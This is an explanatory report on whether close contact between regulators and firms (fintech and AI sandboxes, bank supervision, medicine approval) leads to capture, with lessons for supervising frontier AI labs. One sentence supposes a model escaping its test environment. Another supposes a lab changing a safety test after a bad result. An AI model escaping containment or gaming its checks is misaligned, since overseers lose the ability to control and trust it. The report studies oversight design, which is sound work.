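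On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB said it needed time to examine their effects. Upstart then asked to end its no-action letter, and the CFPB agreed on 8 June. According to Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022), Upstart's reason was that it had to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing quickly. After the letter ended, Upstart could change its model without waiting for the CFPB's review, but it no longer had immunity.

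The duty to give notice worked in Upstart's case, because officials heard about an important change before it happened. But the arrangement failed when they wanted to use that information, because the company could leave. A frontier lab updates its models often and faces much stronger competition, so it would have at least as much reason to leave a voluntary scheme if a review threatened to delay a release. The Upstart case does not show that the company treated borrowers unfairly or that the new variables were harmful, and the bureau's announcement gave no figures on whether borrowers had done better or worse under the letter.

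The bureau also ended its sandbox approval of Payactiv in 2022. Payactiv offers earned wage access, which lets workers draw some of their pay before payday. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that in October 2021 a group of 96 organisations and individuals had criticised the approval and urged the bureau to regulate such products as credit. The group could object because it knew about the approval. Outsiders rarely have that chance when a company gets informal advice from a hub, or when a lab briefs officials on its next model.

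### Lending out a regulator's good name

Brown and Piroska (2022) argue in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* that sandboxes are a form of "riskwashing", meaning roughly that they make risky products look as though the regulator has brought them under control. They think regulators who set up sandboxes have already accepted the industry's story about innovation, and so promote fintech when they should be containing it. The problem they describe resembles cultural capture, except that the harm comes from what the public believes as well as from what officials decide.

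There is good evidence that firms gain credibility from being admitted to a regulator's sandbox. When the consultancy Deloitte interviewed sandbox firms in 2018, they said admission had made them more credible to investors and customers. The FCA's reply that it doesn't pick winners is hard to accept entirely, since it admitted only about a third of applicants and required them to show that consumers would benefit. In its own review, the FCA also counted investors' reassurance as a success of the scheme.

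It is harder to say whether the reassurance is deserved. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox. This suggests that the other firms were getting useful advice about the rules, since a sandbox that only signalled approval should help most firms about equally. But investors may already have trusted executives with legal backgrounds and needed the signal less. The better survival rates are also weak evidence that the sandbox did more than signal approval, although extra money can keep a bad company in business for a while.

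The FCA has a stronger reply in how it treated start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance during their tests. Many could not meet the requirements for insurers, and the FCA suggested that they work with an established insurer instead of relaxing the requirements for them. A regulator that had become lenient with its participants would probably have relaxed them.

Critics in the United States worry more about the legal privileges. Skerry's fact sheet for Public Citizen, *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI* (2026), describes sandboxes as exempting chosen firms from the legal risk of breaking certain rules, and in some cases from civil liability. Knight and Mitchell, writing from the free-market side, warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that the privileges may be unfair to competitors. The British evidence on new start-ups eases the worry about competitors a little, because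 companies outside the sandbox seem to have benefited too. It doesn't address the worry about exemptions, and a customer who loses money to an exempt firm may be worse off than one who loses it to an ordinary firm.

An AI safety institute can give a lab credibility even if it can't grant legal privileges. When a lab says officials tested its model before release, the public may assume the officials approved of it. An institute could limit this by publishing what it tested and found, and by forbidding labs to mention the test without linking to the results. Just stating that testing isn't approval would probably do less, judging by how investors have treated the sandbox.

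### Sandboxes for AI products

Regulators have now set up sandboxes and innovation hubs for AI. These deal mostly with particular products, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's note-taking software, and hardly at all with the underlying frontier models. By late 2026 they had produced much guidance but almost no evidence about harm.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Under *Chapter VI* of the Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. This seems sensible, because the company can be candid with less fear of a fine, and injured customers can still claim compensation.

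At the end, the company gets a report on what it did. Under the European Commission's draft rules, this report is not a declaration that the product complies with the law, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. Yet under the Act, the bodies that assess products must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their work to a reasonable extent. An assessor may find it hard to do that and still judge the product independently.

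The sandboxes have been slow to arrive. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that only Spain had one running in August 2025, and warns that companies might pick whichever country is least strict. A new law has moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. A German pilot with two use cases mainly worked out what companies wanted from a sandbox and how to organise one.

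Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk AI systems, and 11 had finished when it closed in June 2026. Companies received training on the rules, adapted their systems and then checked whether they complied. The main product was a set of technical guides that any company can use. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, does not report which faults the companies found or fixed. The EU's rules for such high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is too soon to see whether the participants comply better than other companies.

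The same amending law lets the Commission's AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This could include some frontier labs' products, but small companies would get priority, and the sandbox would not cover plans to train the next model.

Britain's FCA began AI Live Testing in October 2025. The first group of firms included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the second is testing uses such as AI agents that make payments, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The FCA provides regulatory support, and a technical partner, Advai, helps firms with the testing (Towers, 2026). Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026. In *FS25/5*, the FCA promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The evaluation is unlikely to settle whether the scheme reduces harm, because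 only about five to ten firms are planned for each group, but it could at least list the faults that testing revealed and who found them.

The most informative results so far come from the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applications. Most applicants had a prototype or a product that had not yet reached patients. Three of the seven products went through testing, while experts discussed the other four in workshops, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

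One of the three was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. It is supposed to record what was said, and it might need stricter regulation if it started suggesting diagnoses. Without active guardrails, about 39% of its notes from realistic use went beyond its intended purpose. With guardrails, 20% still did. Fintech sandboxes seldom provided this kind of measurement, which shows how far a safeguard reduced a specific fault.

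The tests also showed that a safeguard can work in the laboratory but make little difference in realistic use. TORTUS's filter for invented content worked in both settings. A second guardrail, meant to stop people from manipulating the system with hostile instructions, kept it within its purpose in laboratory tests but made no significant difference in realistic use, where ordinary users were not trying to manipulate it. That result does not fully fit with the overall fall from 39% to 20%, which was presumably due more to other controls. Similarly, a developer and an institute can agree on a demanding test for a frontier model before release, see the model pass it, and still learn little about what happens when millions of people use it for other things.

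At a workshop on a weight-loss service from the company Numan, each feature looked harmless separately, but participants thought that the combination of medical test data, a long memory and personal advice made the service look like a medical device. An official who had approved the features one at a time could have missed this. Frontier labs also add memory, tools and permissions to their models step by step, so regulators who engage early would need to review the whole product periodically.

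Participants also worried that doctors would check the notes less carefully as their trust grew. TORTUS scored 0.989 out of 1 for precision in realistic use, so doctors might miss the remaining errors. The MHRA therefore advises developers to keep monitoring human review after launch and not to treat it as a fixed safeguard.

These findings have two limits. "Real-world" testing in the Airlock used past or synthetic data and stayed separate from patients' care, so it could not show whether any patient was better or worse off. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* also makes clear that the companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, although the agency helped to shape the questions and methods. An outside firm, Woodnewton, evaluated the programme through surveys, interviews and observation, and found that participants were pleased with the open discussion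 and wanted the MHRA to turn it into clearer guidance. The agency has funding for another three years, which would be long enough to follow some of these products into hospitals and count the errors that reach patients.

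## Does constant dialogue make bank supervisors lenient?

The companies in Britain's AI Airlock dealt with their regulator for about a year, whereas America's largest banks deal with theirs all the time. If long contact makes officials lenient, the effect should show up in bank supervision, where economists also have decades of data on bad loans and bank failures.

Supervision mainly gives officials access to a bank's records, computer models and staff, and they also hear about many of its plans. Banks need supervisors' permission for some things, such as a merger, but usually not for a new kind of loan. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, observes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that banks may work much harder to resolve supervisors' complaints when they want a merger approved. He led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, so he is partly judging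 a system he helped to run.

### What a supervision team does

In 2014 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had between 8 and 21 people working on each of the largest and most complex firms it oversaw. The average team had 12, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, according to *Supervising large, complex financial institutions*. Each team's head talked to the bank's chief executive and directors, while other members dealt with the finance chief or the managers of particular businesses.

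The bank sends the team daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team can demand any other document the bank produces. Members often ask several managers the same question, because inconsistent answers may point to a problem. They might ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" So much information arrives that they mostly look for changes. If something worries them, they can ask for more data and meetings or open a formal examination. They often prefer the less formal route because it is quicker and more flexible.

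A team can also respond to a new product before any rule covers it. Tarullo thinks regulators may be wise to gain some experience with a product before they set a requirement such as a capital charge. In the meantime, supervisors can question the bank about the risks and informally suggest changes, which banks usually make. What supervisors learn may shape a later rule.

When supervisors want a bank to correct something, they can choose from several measures of increasing severity, and they need not start with the mildest. The figures below cover the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed from January 2011 to November 2014.

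| Measure | What it means for the bank | Does the public find out? | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | It must fix a problem within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | It must start fixing an urgent or repeated problem at once | No | 160 |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | It agrees to fix problems, often under restrictions until it does | No | 20 |
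| Formal action, such as a cease and desist order | It faces fines or limits on growth if it disobeys | Usually | 20 |

About 97% of these measures were of the two mildest kinds. This could mean that supervisors were reluctant to punish anyone, or that banks mostly did as they were told. The slow repairs are a little more worrying. Ordinary matters resolved by the end of the period had taken the banks 1.4 years on average, and the unresolved ones were already 1.7 years old on average. But these figures don't measure whether the banks became safer.

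### Does more attention reduce risk?

Supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on banks they rate as risky, so comparing banks that get a lot of attention with banks that get little would be misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would therefore be one of the largest in St Louis but small by New York standards.

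Hirtle and colleagues expected each district's managers to concentrate on their own biggest banks, and confidential timesheets from 2006 to 2014 showed that they did. The five or so largest banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and official rating would predict. The economists then matched these banks with similar banks in other districts that ranked lower there.

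The banks that got more attention had 15 to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending, and they set money aside for losses more cautiously. The economists estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10% less volatile earnings. That made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

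If familiarity had made supervisors lenient enough to cancel out the benefits of their attention, these banks should have been at least as risky as the others. Leniency could explain their better loan figures, since a lenient supervisor might let a bank disguise its bad loans, but it less easily explains why their share returns were also steadier.

The timesheets count hours, though, including those spent alone with a loan file, so they don't directly measure dialogue. The matching also excludes most of the largest banks, which have big dedicated teams. Hirtle and colleagues accept that a leading regional bank may be cautious for other reasons, such as protecting a valuable local business. All three worked for the New York Fed, which had an obvious interest in the answer.

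An episode from the 1980s supports their result. Savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, had their own federal supervisors. In 1983 the government moved one of the supervisors' regional offices from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas no longer had enough influence in Congress to keep it. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 supervision staff quit instead of moving, and that only two field agents remained to watch almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

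In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) could isolate the effect of losing the supervisors because the rules stayed the same. The institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close institutions that were already insolvent. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche reported no such pattern at similar institutions under a different supervisor.

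In 1986, regulators in Washington sent 250 examiners and supervisors from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, reports that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

This is strong evidence that supervision matters, but weaker evidence that dialogue does. The examiners who arrived in 1986 were strangers on a short visit, so whatever they achieved did not depend on years of acquaintance. Two studies that Hirtle and colleagues summarise offer more support for closeness. They found that banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed, though this may simply be because the banks had fewer visits.

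### Future jobs and deference

Supervisors might still favour particular banks, and the usual suspicion is that they go easy on those that might later hire them. In 2014 the economists Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of public CVs to trace people moving between banking and its regulators. They found that more supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect the opposite. The economists thought banks were hiring people who understood the rules that officials had begun to enforce. Tarullo finds this persuasive, partly because he expects banks to want rigorous analysts.

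Research on patents points the other way. Tabakovic and Wollmann reported in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The commissioners in von Knebel's review who became friendlier to an industry before joining it also fit the suspicion. The difference may be partly that a patent examiner has much personal control over each application. At the New York Fed, the team proposes a large bank's rating, colleagues review it, and a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve makes the final decision, so a single supervisor has less to offer a bank in the kind of exchange Laffont and Tirole model.

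Committees protect less well against attitudes their members share. In 2009 the New York Fed had David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, lead a review of how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Staff told the reviewers that colleagues deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One employee claimed to have seen capture set in during their first three weeks on the job. The New York Fed did not formally adopt or publish the draft report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

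The Beim report is the most direct evidence of cultural capture here, although it rests on what staff remembered after the financial crisis. It also describes staff who were reluctant to contradict their bosses, a problem that had little to do with bankers. A supervisor with that reluctance may keep quiet about a dangerous bank even if she dislikes the bankers.

Ten years later, in 2019, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on another supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), titled *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture*. The GAO criticised the OCC's safeguards, but weak safeguards don't prove that any bank had captured its supervisors.

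### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served start-ups and technology companies, quadrupled in size in a few years. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term government-backed bonds. Its securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce their value by about 6%.

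Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which reduced the market value of the bank's bonds. At the end of the year the bank reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. The rules let a bank of its size leave losses on unsold bonds out of its capital figures, so its reported capital remained well above the minimum.

Supervisors had noticed some of the problems. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. But Tarullo went through the published records and found that supervisors had looked almost exclusively at the bank's procedures for managing its cash needs and hardly at how much cash it could raise. He found no sign that they understood how badly rising interest rates had hurt the bank.

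In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required cash buffer, which it calculated with its own stress test. Managers argued that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real". Supervisors may have accepted this argument, and they took no action. When other internal models gave unwelcome results, the bank changed the models' assumptions and carried on as before. Supervisors again failed to respond quickly or firmly. A model that Federal Reserve staff used in Washington had also pointed to a possible cash problem, but the public record shows no follow-up.

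On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day.

If supervisors accepted the managers' account of the shortfall, that looks like informational capture, because they were reasoning from the bank's premises. Inexperience could equally explain it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the staff who had supervised the bank while it was smaller lacked expertise. He also found signs that senior officials had made it harder to start formal enforcement. Tarullo points out that the reviews seldom reveal who argued for what, so some staff may have raised the right concerns and lost the argument.

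The case is also a biased sample of supervision, because the public usually sees supervisors' work only after a bank fails and doesn't hear about the banks they saved.

### Other reasons supervisors hold back

Tarullo thinks the way agencies are organised explains more of supervisors' leniency than capture does, though he doesn't deny that capture happens. This matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the other.

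| Why supervisors might go easy | What one would expect to see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A team gets softer the longer it stays with one bank | Rotation and outside reviewers |
| Slow procedures | Staff spot a problem, but months pass before anyone acts | Deadlines and named decision-makers |
| Weak incentives | Staff cover their superiors' priorities and miss other dangers | Protection for staff who raise unpopular concerns |
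| Unclear purpose | Officials agree on the facts but not on whether the risk is too high | A stated standard |

Silicon Valley Bank fits the middle two rows fairly well. Tarullo has asked many supervisors why the fear of a later inquiry doesn't make them tougher. They generally tell him that any particular bank will probably not fail, while a supervisor who departs from her superiors' priorities suffers for it immediately. If a bank has a 1% chance of failing each year and the head of its supervisory team stays for 2.3 years, the average at the New York Fed, the chance that it fails while she is in charge is about 2%.

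Agency leaders can't watch what every team does, so they issue lists of priorities. Staff who work through the list are fairly safe from blame, even if the bank later collapses because of something not on it. So leaders who want tough supervision can end up discouraging their staff from looking for new dangers. The lists also encourage staff to pester banks about minor faults, so the same team can be too strict about paperwork and too lenient about something that could make the bank fail.

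Supervisors also tend to be more lenient in good times. Tarullo cites research on confidential records by Beyhaghi and co-authors, which found that examiners were more permissive when the economy was expanding and stricter after a period of stress. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many with heavy losses on such loans. A supervisor who gave way to that pressure would have helped the banks even without close contact with bankers.

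Complaints about supervisors also come mostly from banks. A bank that finds its supervisors too harsh can go to their superiors or to a member of Congress, but the public usually can't tell that supervisors have missed something until much later.

Unclear purpose is probably the deepest of these problems. Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but never specified how safe. It could hardly want them to eliminate all risk, because that would eliminate most lending. An agency also can't limit each bank to, say, a 1% chance of failure, because nobody can measure that chance directly. The rules instead set minimums for things officials can measure, such as capital.

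Tarullo proposes that supervisors should protect the level of safety that banking rules were meant to achieve. They should step in if a bank obeys the letter of a rule while taking much more risk than the rule's drafters assumed, but they should not quietly raise the standard for everyone. Silicon Valley Bank is an example, because its capital figures looked healthy when its equity was worthless. The proposal would give supervisors a clearer task and outsiders a basis for evaluating their work, although deciding how much safety a rule was meant to provide would still take judgement.

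Changing the party in power does not seem to solve the problem. Supervision of the three large banks that failed in the spring of 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, had been weak for several years, under agency leaders appointed by both Republican and Democratic presidents. Since 2025, President Trump's appointees have deliberately relaxed supervision. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%, and a large bank can now count as well managed even if supervisors find its governance and controls deficient. Leaders can loosen supervision this way without changing a published rule, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". Staff who follow such instructions are lenient because of a political decision, not because they are friendly with bankers.

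### Rotation and cross-firm reviews

The Federal Reserve requires the head of a supervision team to leave the post within five years, with occasional exceptions, and the New York Fed applies the limit to the whole team. The limit is meant to keep supervisors from adopting the bank's point of view while giving them time to understand the bank. Team heads have left much sooner than the limit requires. Their successors often inherit unresolved problems because these take so long to fix.

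*Supervising large, complex financial institutions* explains the reasons for rotation but does not try to measure whether it works. The outsiders who restrained the Texas lenders in 1986 offer some indirect support for rotation, but they filled a nearly empty office rather than replacing a team that had grown too friendly. A better test would compare how strictly teams treat the same kind of fault in their first and fourth years at a bank.

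The New York Fed has also moved its teams out of the banks' buildings. Their staff spent about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55% in 2014. The New York Fed made the move partly to make the staff more independent, and better remote access to the banks' systems made it practical.

In cross-firm reviews, supervisors examine the same issue at several banks. If one bank insists that a safeguard is impossible, they may be able to point to a competitor that already has it. In 2014 the New York Fed's teams spent about half their time on cross-firm work, and specialists from different teams generally met every week to share information.

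The Federal Reserve has built a system of committees around such comparisons for the eight most important American banks. Staff can raise a worry informally with colleagues before telling the bank, so they risk less if they are wrong. Tarullo thinks this makes the system better than ordinary supervision at finding hidden weaknesses, but he finds its success hard to evaluate. Some participants have also told him it had become rigid. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve began requiring specific approval for every cross-firm review. Tarullo accepts that some limit was reasonable if supervisors were using the reviews to impose identical procedures on every bank, but he thinks this one may go too far.

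Slow decisions need a different remedy. After the 2023 failures, the Government Accountability Office suggested a clearer process for passing concerns upwards. Tarullo proposes naming the officials who must decide and giving them deadlines. He doubts that small reforms will be enough, because the Federal Reserve's criticism of its supervision before 2008 is much like its criticism after the 2023 failures.

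He mainly hopes for an AI system that would search banks' data for signs of trouble, though he admits this is speculative. Supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record their decision, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. Software has no career to protect, so it could flag unpopular concerns without that risk. The written record might be just as valuable, and agencies could introduce it without AI.

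### Would this work for frontier labs?

The United States could afford to supervise its few frontier labs as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks. Five teams as large as the New York Fed's, including the risk specialists, would need about 105 people, and recruiting them would be harder than funding their salaries.

Another reason for continuous oversight is that banks and AI labs can change quickly. Between annual inspections, a bank can shift its money into a risky new business, and a lab can start using an unreleased model. Supervisors with legal powers could follow a lab's plans as they changed, read logs of what its models had done, and repeat a safety test if the result looked odd. Outside assessors already work inside some labs, but they have no power to order a correction.

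At first, such a supervisor would probably check how a lab manages risk and leave most of the testing to the lab's staff, much as the Federal Reserve does with banks. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the danger of stopping there. A lab could have an impressive safety committee and a detailed policy while its latest model was finding ways out of the test environment.

The harder problem is the lack of an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Bank supervisors can't directly observe a bank's chance of failure either, but they can check figures on capital, cash and bad loans against hundreds of past failures. Those figures also let economists test whether supervision works. An economist repeating the study of district rankings with frontier labs would have too few labs and no equivalent of a bad-loan ratio.

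The lack of settled measures is also one reason supporters of AI supervision prefer flexible judgement to fixed rules. But relying on judgement would put AI supervisors in the position of American bank supervisors in the 1960s, who had few detailed rules and in effect decided for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Outsiders, and perhaps the supervisors themselves, would find it hard to tell a lenient decision from a reasonable one.

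Supervisors would also find it harder to challenge a lab about its own tests than a bank about its models. When Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its models, supervisors could have compared the new results with the bank's actual deposits and bonds. If a lab changes a safety test after a bad result, it may have corrected a real flaw, but supervisors would have much less evidence to check that explanation against.

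## Does advice before approval make medicines and aircraft safer?

Officials who approve medicines and aircraft judge one product at a time against agreed standards, and they can keep it off the market. Often the same agency advised the developer years earlier, when the product and its tests could still be changed. A bad decision can kill people, and the investigations that follow show outsiders the dealings between the agency and the company in unusual detail.

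### How medicines agencies give advice

At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the same committee of experts adopts the advice a company receives and later recommends whether to approve its medicine. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) describes the process. A working party of 24 experts, about a fifth of whom also sit on the committee, drafts the advice. Two members of the working party coordinate each request, and each picks a team to help answer the company's questions. When the company applies for approval, the committee appoints two "rapporteurs", whose teams assess the trial data independently before the whole committee votes.

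Companies pay a fee for the advice, according to Mezher's *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval* (2015). Many ask for it late. In 2016, 56% of requests concerned medicines in phase III, the large trials that usually come last before an application, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017). The content of the advice is confidential, but EMA has included patients in the process for many years, according to *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* by Murphy, Bere and colleagues. An agency can apparently let some outsiders into early talks without opening them to everyone.

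In the United States, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for one of four types of formal meeting. Some are for particular situations, such as a stalled development programme, while a "Type C" meeting can cover a wide range of questions. According to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, FDA is supposed to share minutes with the company within 30 days of a formal meeting. A project manager is also supposed to record "substantive" phone calls, but FDA's reference guide does not define the word.

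### Following advice and winning approval

In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, Hofer, Jakobsson and Zafiropoulos (2015) examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012 and found that companies that followed EMA's advice won approval more often. In 118 cases, they could check whether the company had followed the advice. They looked at the main trials' chief measure of benefit, comparison treatment and statistical method.

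| Applications | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant advice | 89 | 70% |
| Relevant advice | 143 | 74% |
| Advisers found the trial plan acceptable | 39 | 85% |
| Advisers found it unacceptable and the company changed it | 50 | 86% |
| Advisers found it unacceptable and the company did not change it as advised | 29 | 41% |

Results for companies that asked for advice and those that didn't differed by only four or five percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few applications. The gap was much larger between companies that followed the advice and those that didn't. Companies that fixed a poor plan did about as well as those whose plans were acceptable from the start.

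That difference could reflect better trials, lenient assessors or better-run companies. The study's count of "major objections", the serious faults that assessors raise while reviewing an application, provides some evidence for the last explanation.

| Subject of the objection | Average when the company followed the advice | Average when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing quality and laboratory work | 1.64 | 4.25 |
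| Whether the medicine works in patients | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| Whether it is safe in patients | 0.86 | 1.42 |

The gap was widest for objections about manufacturing, even though the comparison concerned advice on clinical trials, which should have had little effect on such objections. This suggests that the companies that followed the clinical advice were better prepared in general, although some may also have taken separate advice on manufacturing. The advice was probably only part of the reason they won approval.

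Companies that asked for advice before their main trials also followed it more often (70 of 90) than those that asked during them (18 of 28). The groups are small, but the result fits the argument that early advice is easier to act on, since a company can't easily change what it is measuring in the middle of a trial.

None of this evidence measures safety directly. An agency approves a medicine if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, and a cancer drug can meet that test while making many patients ill. The three features that Hofer and colleagues checked are mainly about proving that a medicine works. The assessors' objections about safety come closest, but they don't show what happened to patients.

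A better study would follow approved medicines for years and count withdrawals, serious new warnings and injuries. The 2008 to 2012 applications would be too few for a reliable answer, because only 13 of the medicines whose makers had not followed the advice won approval. If one in five later needed a serious warning, that would be only two or three medicines. Such a study would also miss one of the main ways advice could protect people, which is by making trials good enough to expose a bad drug before anyone sells it.

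Trial volunteers may benefit sooner. EMA told the Ombudsman that good advice spares patients from taking part in trials that can't answer the research question. The 50 repaired plans give this claim some support, whatever happened to the medicines afterwards.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, opened an inquiry into whether earlier contact might influence EMA's evaluations. EMA already used separate staff for advice and evaluation, but its outside experts could do both. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had also coordinated advice on the same medicine. Only about two-thirds of medicines had received advice, so the share among those was probably nearer 15%. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had been coordinators.

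EMA saw this familiarity partly as an advantage. Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement* reports that its director, Guido Rasi, said early contact let future assessors get to know a product and so work more efficiently. Nearly all the national agencies and companies that replied to O'Reilly found the safeguards adequate. They argued that some diseases have very few experts and that excluding any of them could harm patients. Many academics and civil society groups replied that an expert who had approved a trial's design might be reluctant to criticise it later.

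O'Reilly thought such reluctance natural, although her decision names no medicine that EMA misjudged because of it. EMA may be able to test whether giving advice makes rapporteurs lenient, because it holds two independent reports on the same application when only one of the two rapporteurs gave the advice. If advisers become lenient, their reports should contain fewer or milder objections. Rapporteurs also differ in expertise, so a reliable comparison would need many pairs of reports.

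Prescrire International's *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) called for a bigger change, with EMA setting trial standards through public guidelines instead of confidential advice to each company. Guidelines would treat companies equally and let outsiders object. They would work less well for a new kind of treatment, because EMA might not know what to write until it saw a company's plan. Companies also warned O'Reilly that they would hesitate to ask for advice if EMA published it before approval, because competitors could read it.

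EMA became more open about its advice while the inquiry was running. In June 2018 it began describing the topics of its advice in assessment reports for medicines in a priority scheme, and in January 2019 it extended this to all medicines. It also said it intended to explain why an expert who had advised on a medicine was later evaluating it.

O'Reilly went further in July 2019, when she closed the inquiry with five suggestions. She wanted EMA to separate advisers from evaluators as far as possible and to ensure that at least one rapporteur had not played a prominent part in the advice. If EMA considered it necessary to appoint a former adviser, she wanted it to publish its reasons. She also asked EMA to publish a log of early contacts, including the experts' names, once it had authorised a medicine.

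### Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

Aducanumab is an antibody that reduces amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two large trials in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, after an independent analysis found they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a Type C meeting, which took place in June 2019, and there FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

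Over the following year, Biogen and FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to the House committees, whose staff had read more than 500,000 pages of documents. The detailed count in the committees' report is 118, with 52 working-group meetings and 66 other calls and exchanges. The true number is unknown because the records are incomplete. Nobody made an official record of the 66 other calls and exchanges. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to FDA, which had not filed all of them by the time it approved the drug.

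FDA's statisticians were in the working group at first. In September 2019, one of them told colleagues that the data were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, after the statisticians had raised such concerns, the group stopped inviting them.

Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and FDA consulted a panel of outside experts. The agency and the company normally write separate briefings for such a panel, but this time they wrote one together, which FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA's statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that FDA had drafted into Biogen's part of the document, so the panel read one of the agency's points as if it were the company's.

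Even so, none of the panel's 11 members recommended approval. In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. Within three weeks the agency switched to its accelerated route, which lets it approve a drug based on an indirect sign that the drug is likely to help. It approved aducanumab on 7 June because the drug reduced plaque, without asking the panel about the new route. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm whether patients benefited.

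FDA had by then reviewed its own conduct, after two letters of complaint from the consumer group Public Citizen. The review concluded that the contact before the application was appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment, although it "exceeded the norm in some respects". It criticised the joint briefing, because FDA's offices disagreed about the drug, and recommended keeping notes of contacts between formal meetings. FDA was still making such changes in August 2022. After the congressional report appeared, the agency said it often talks to companies during the approval process and was considering the recommendations, and Biogen stood by its integrity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*.

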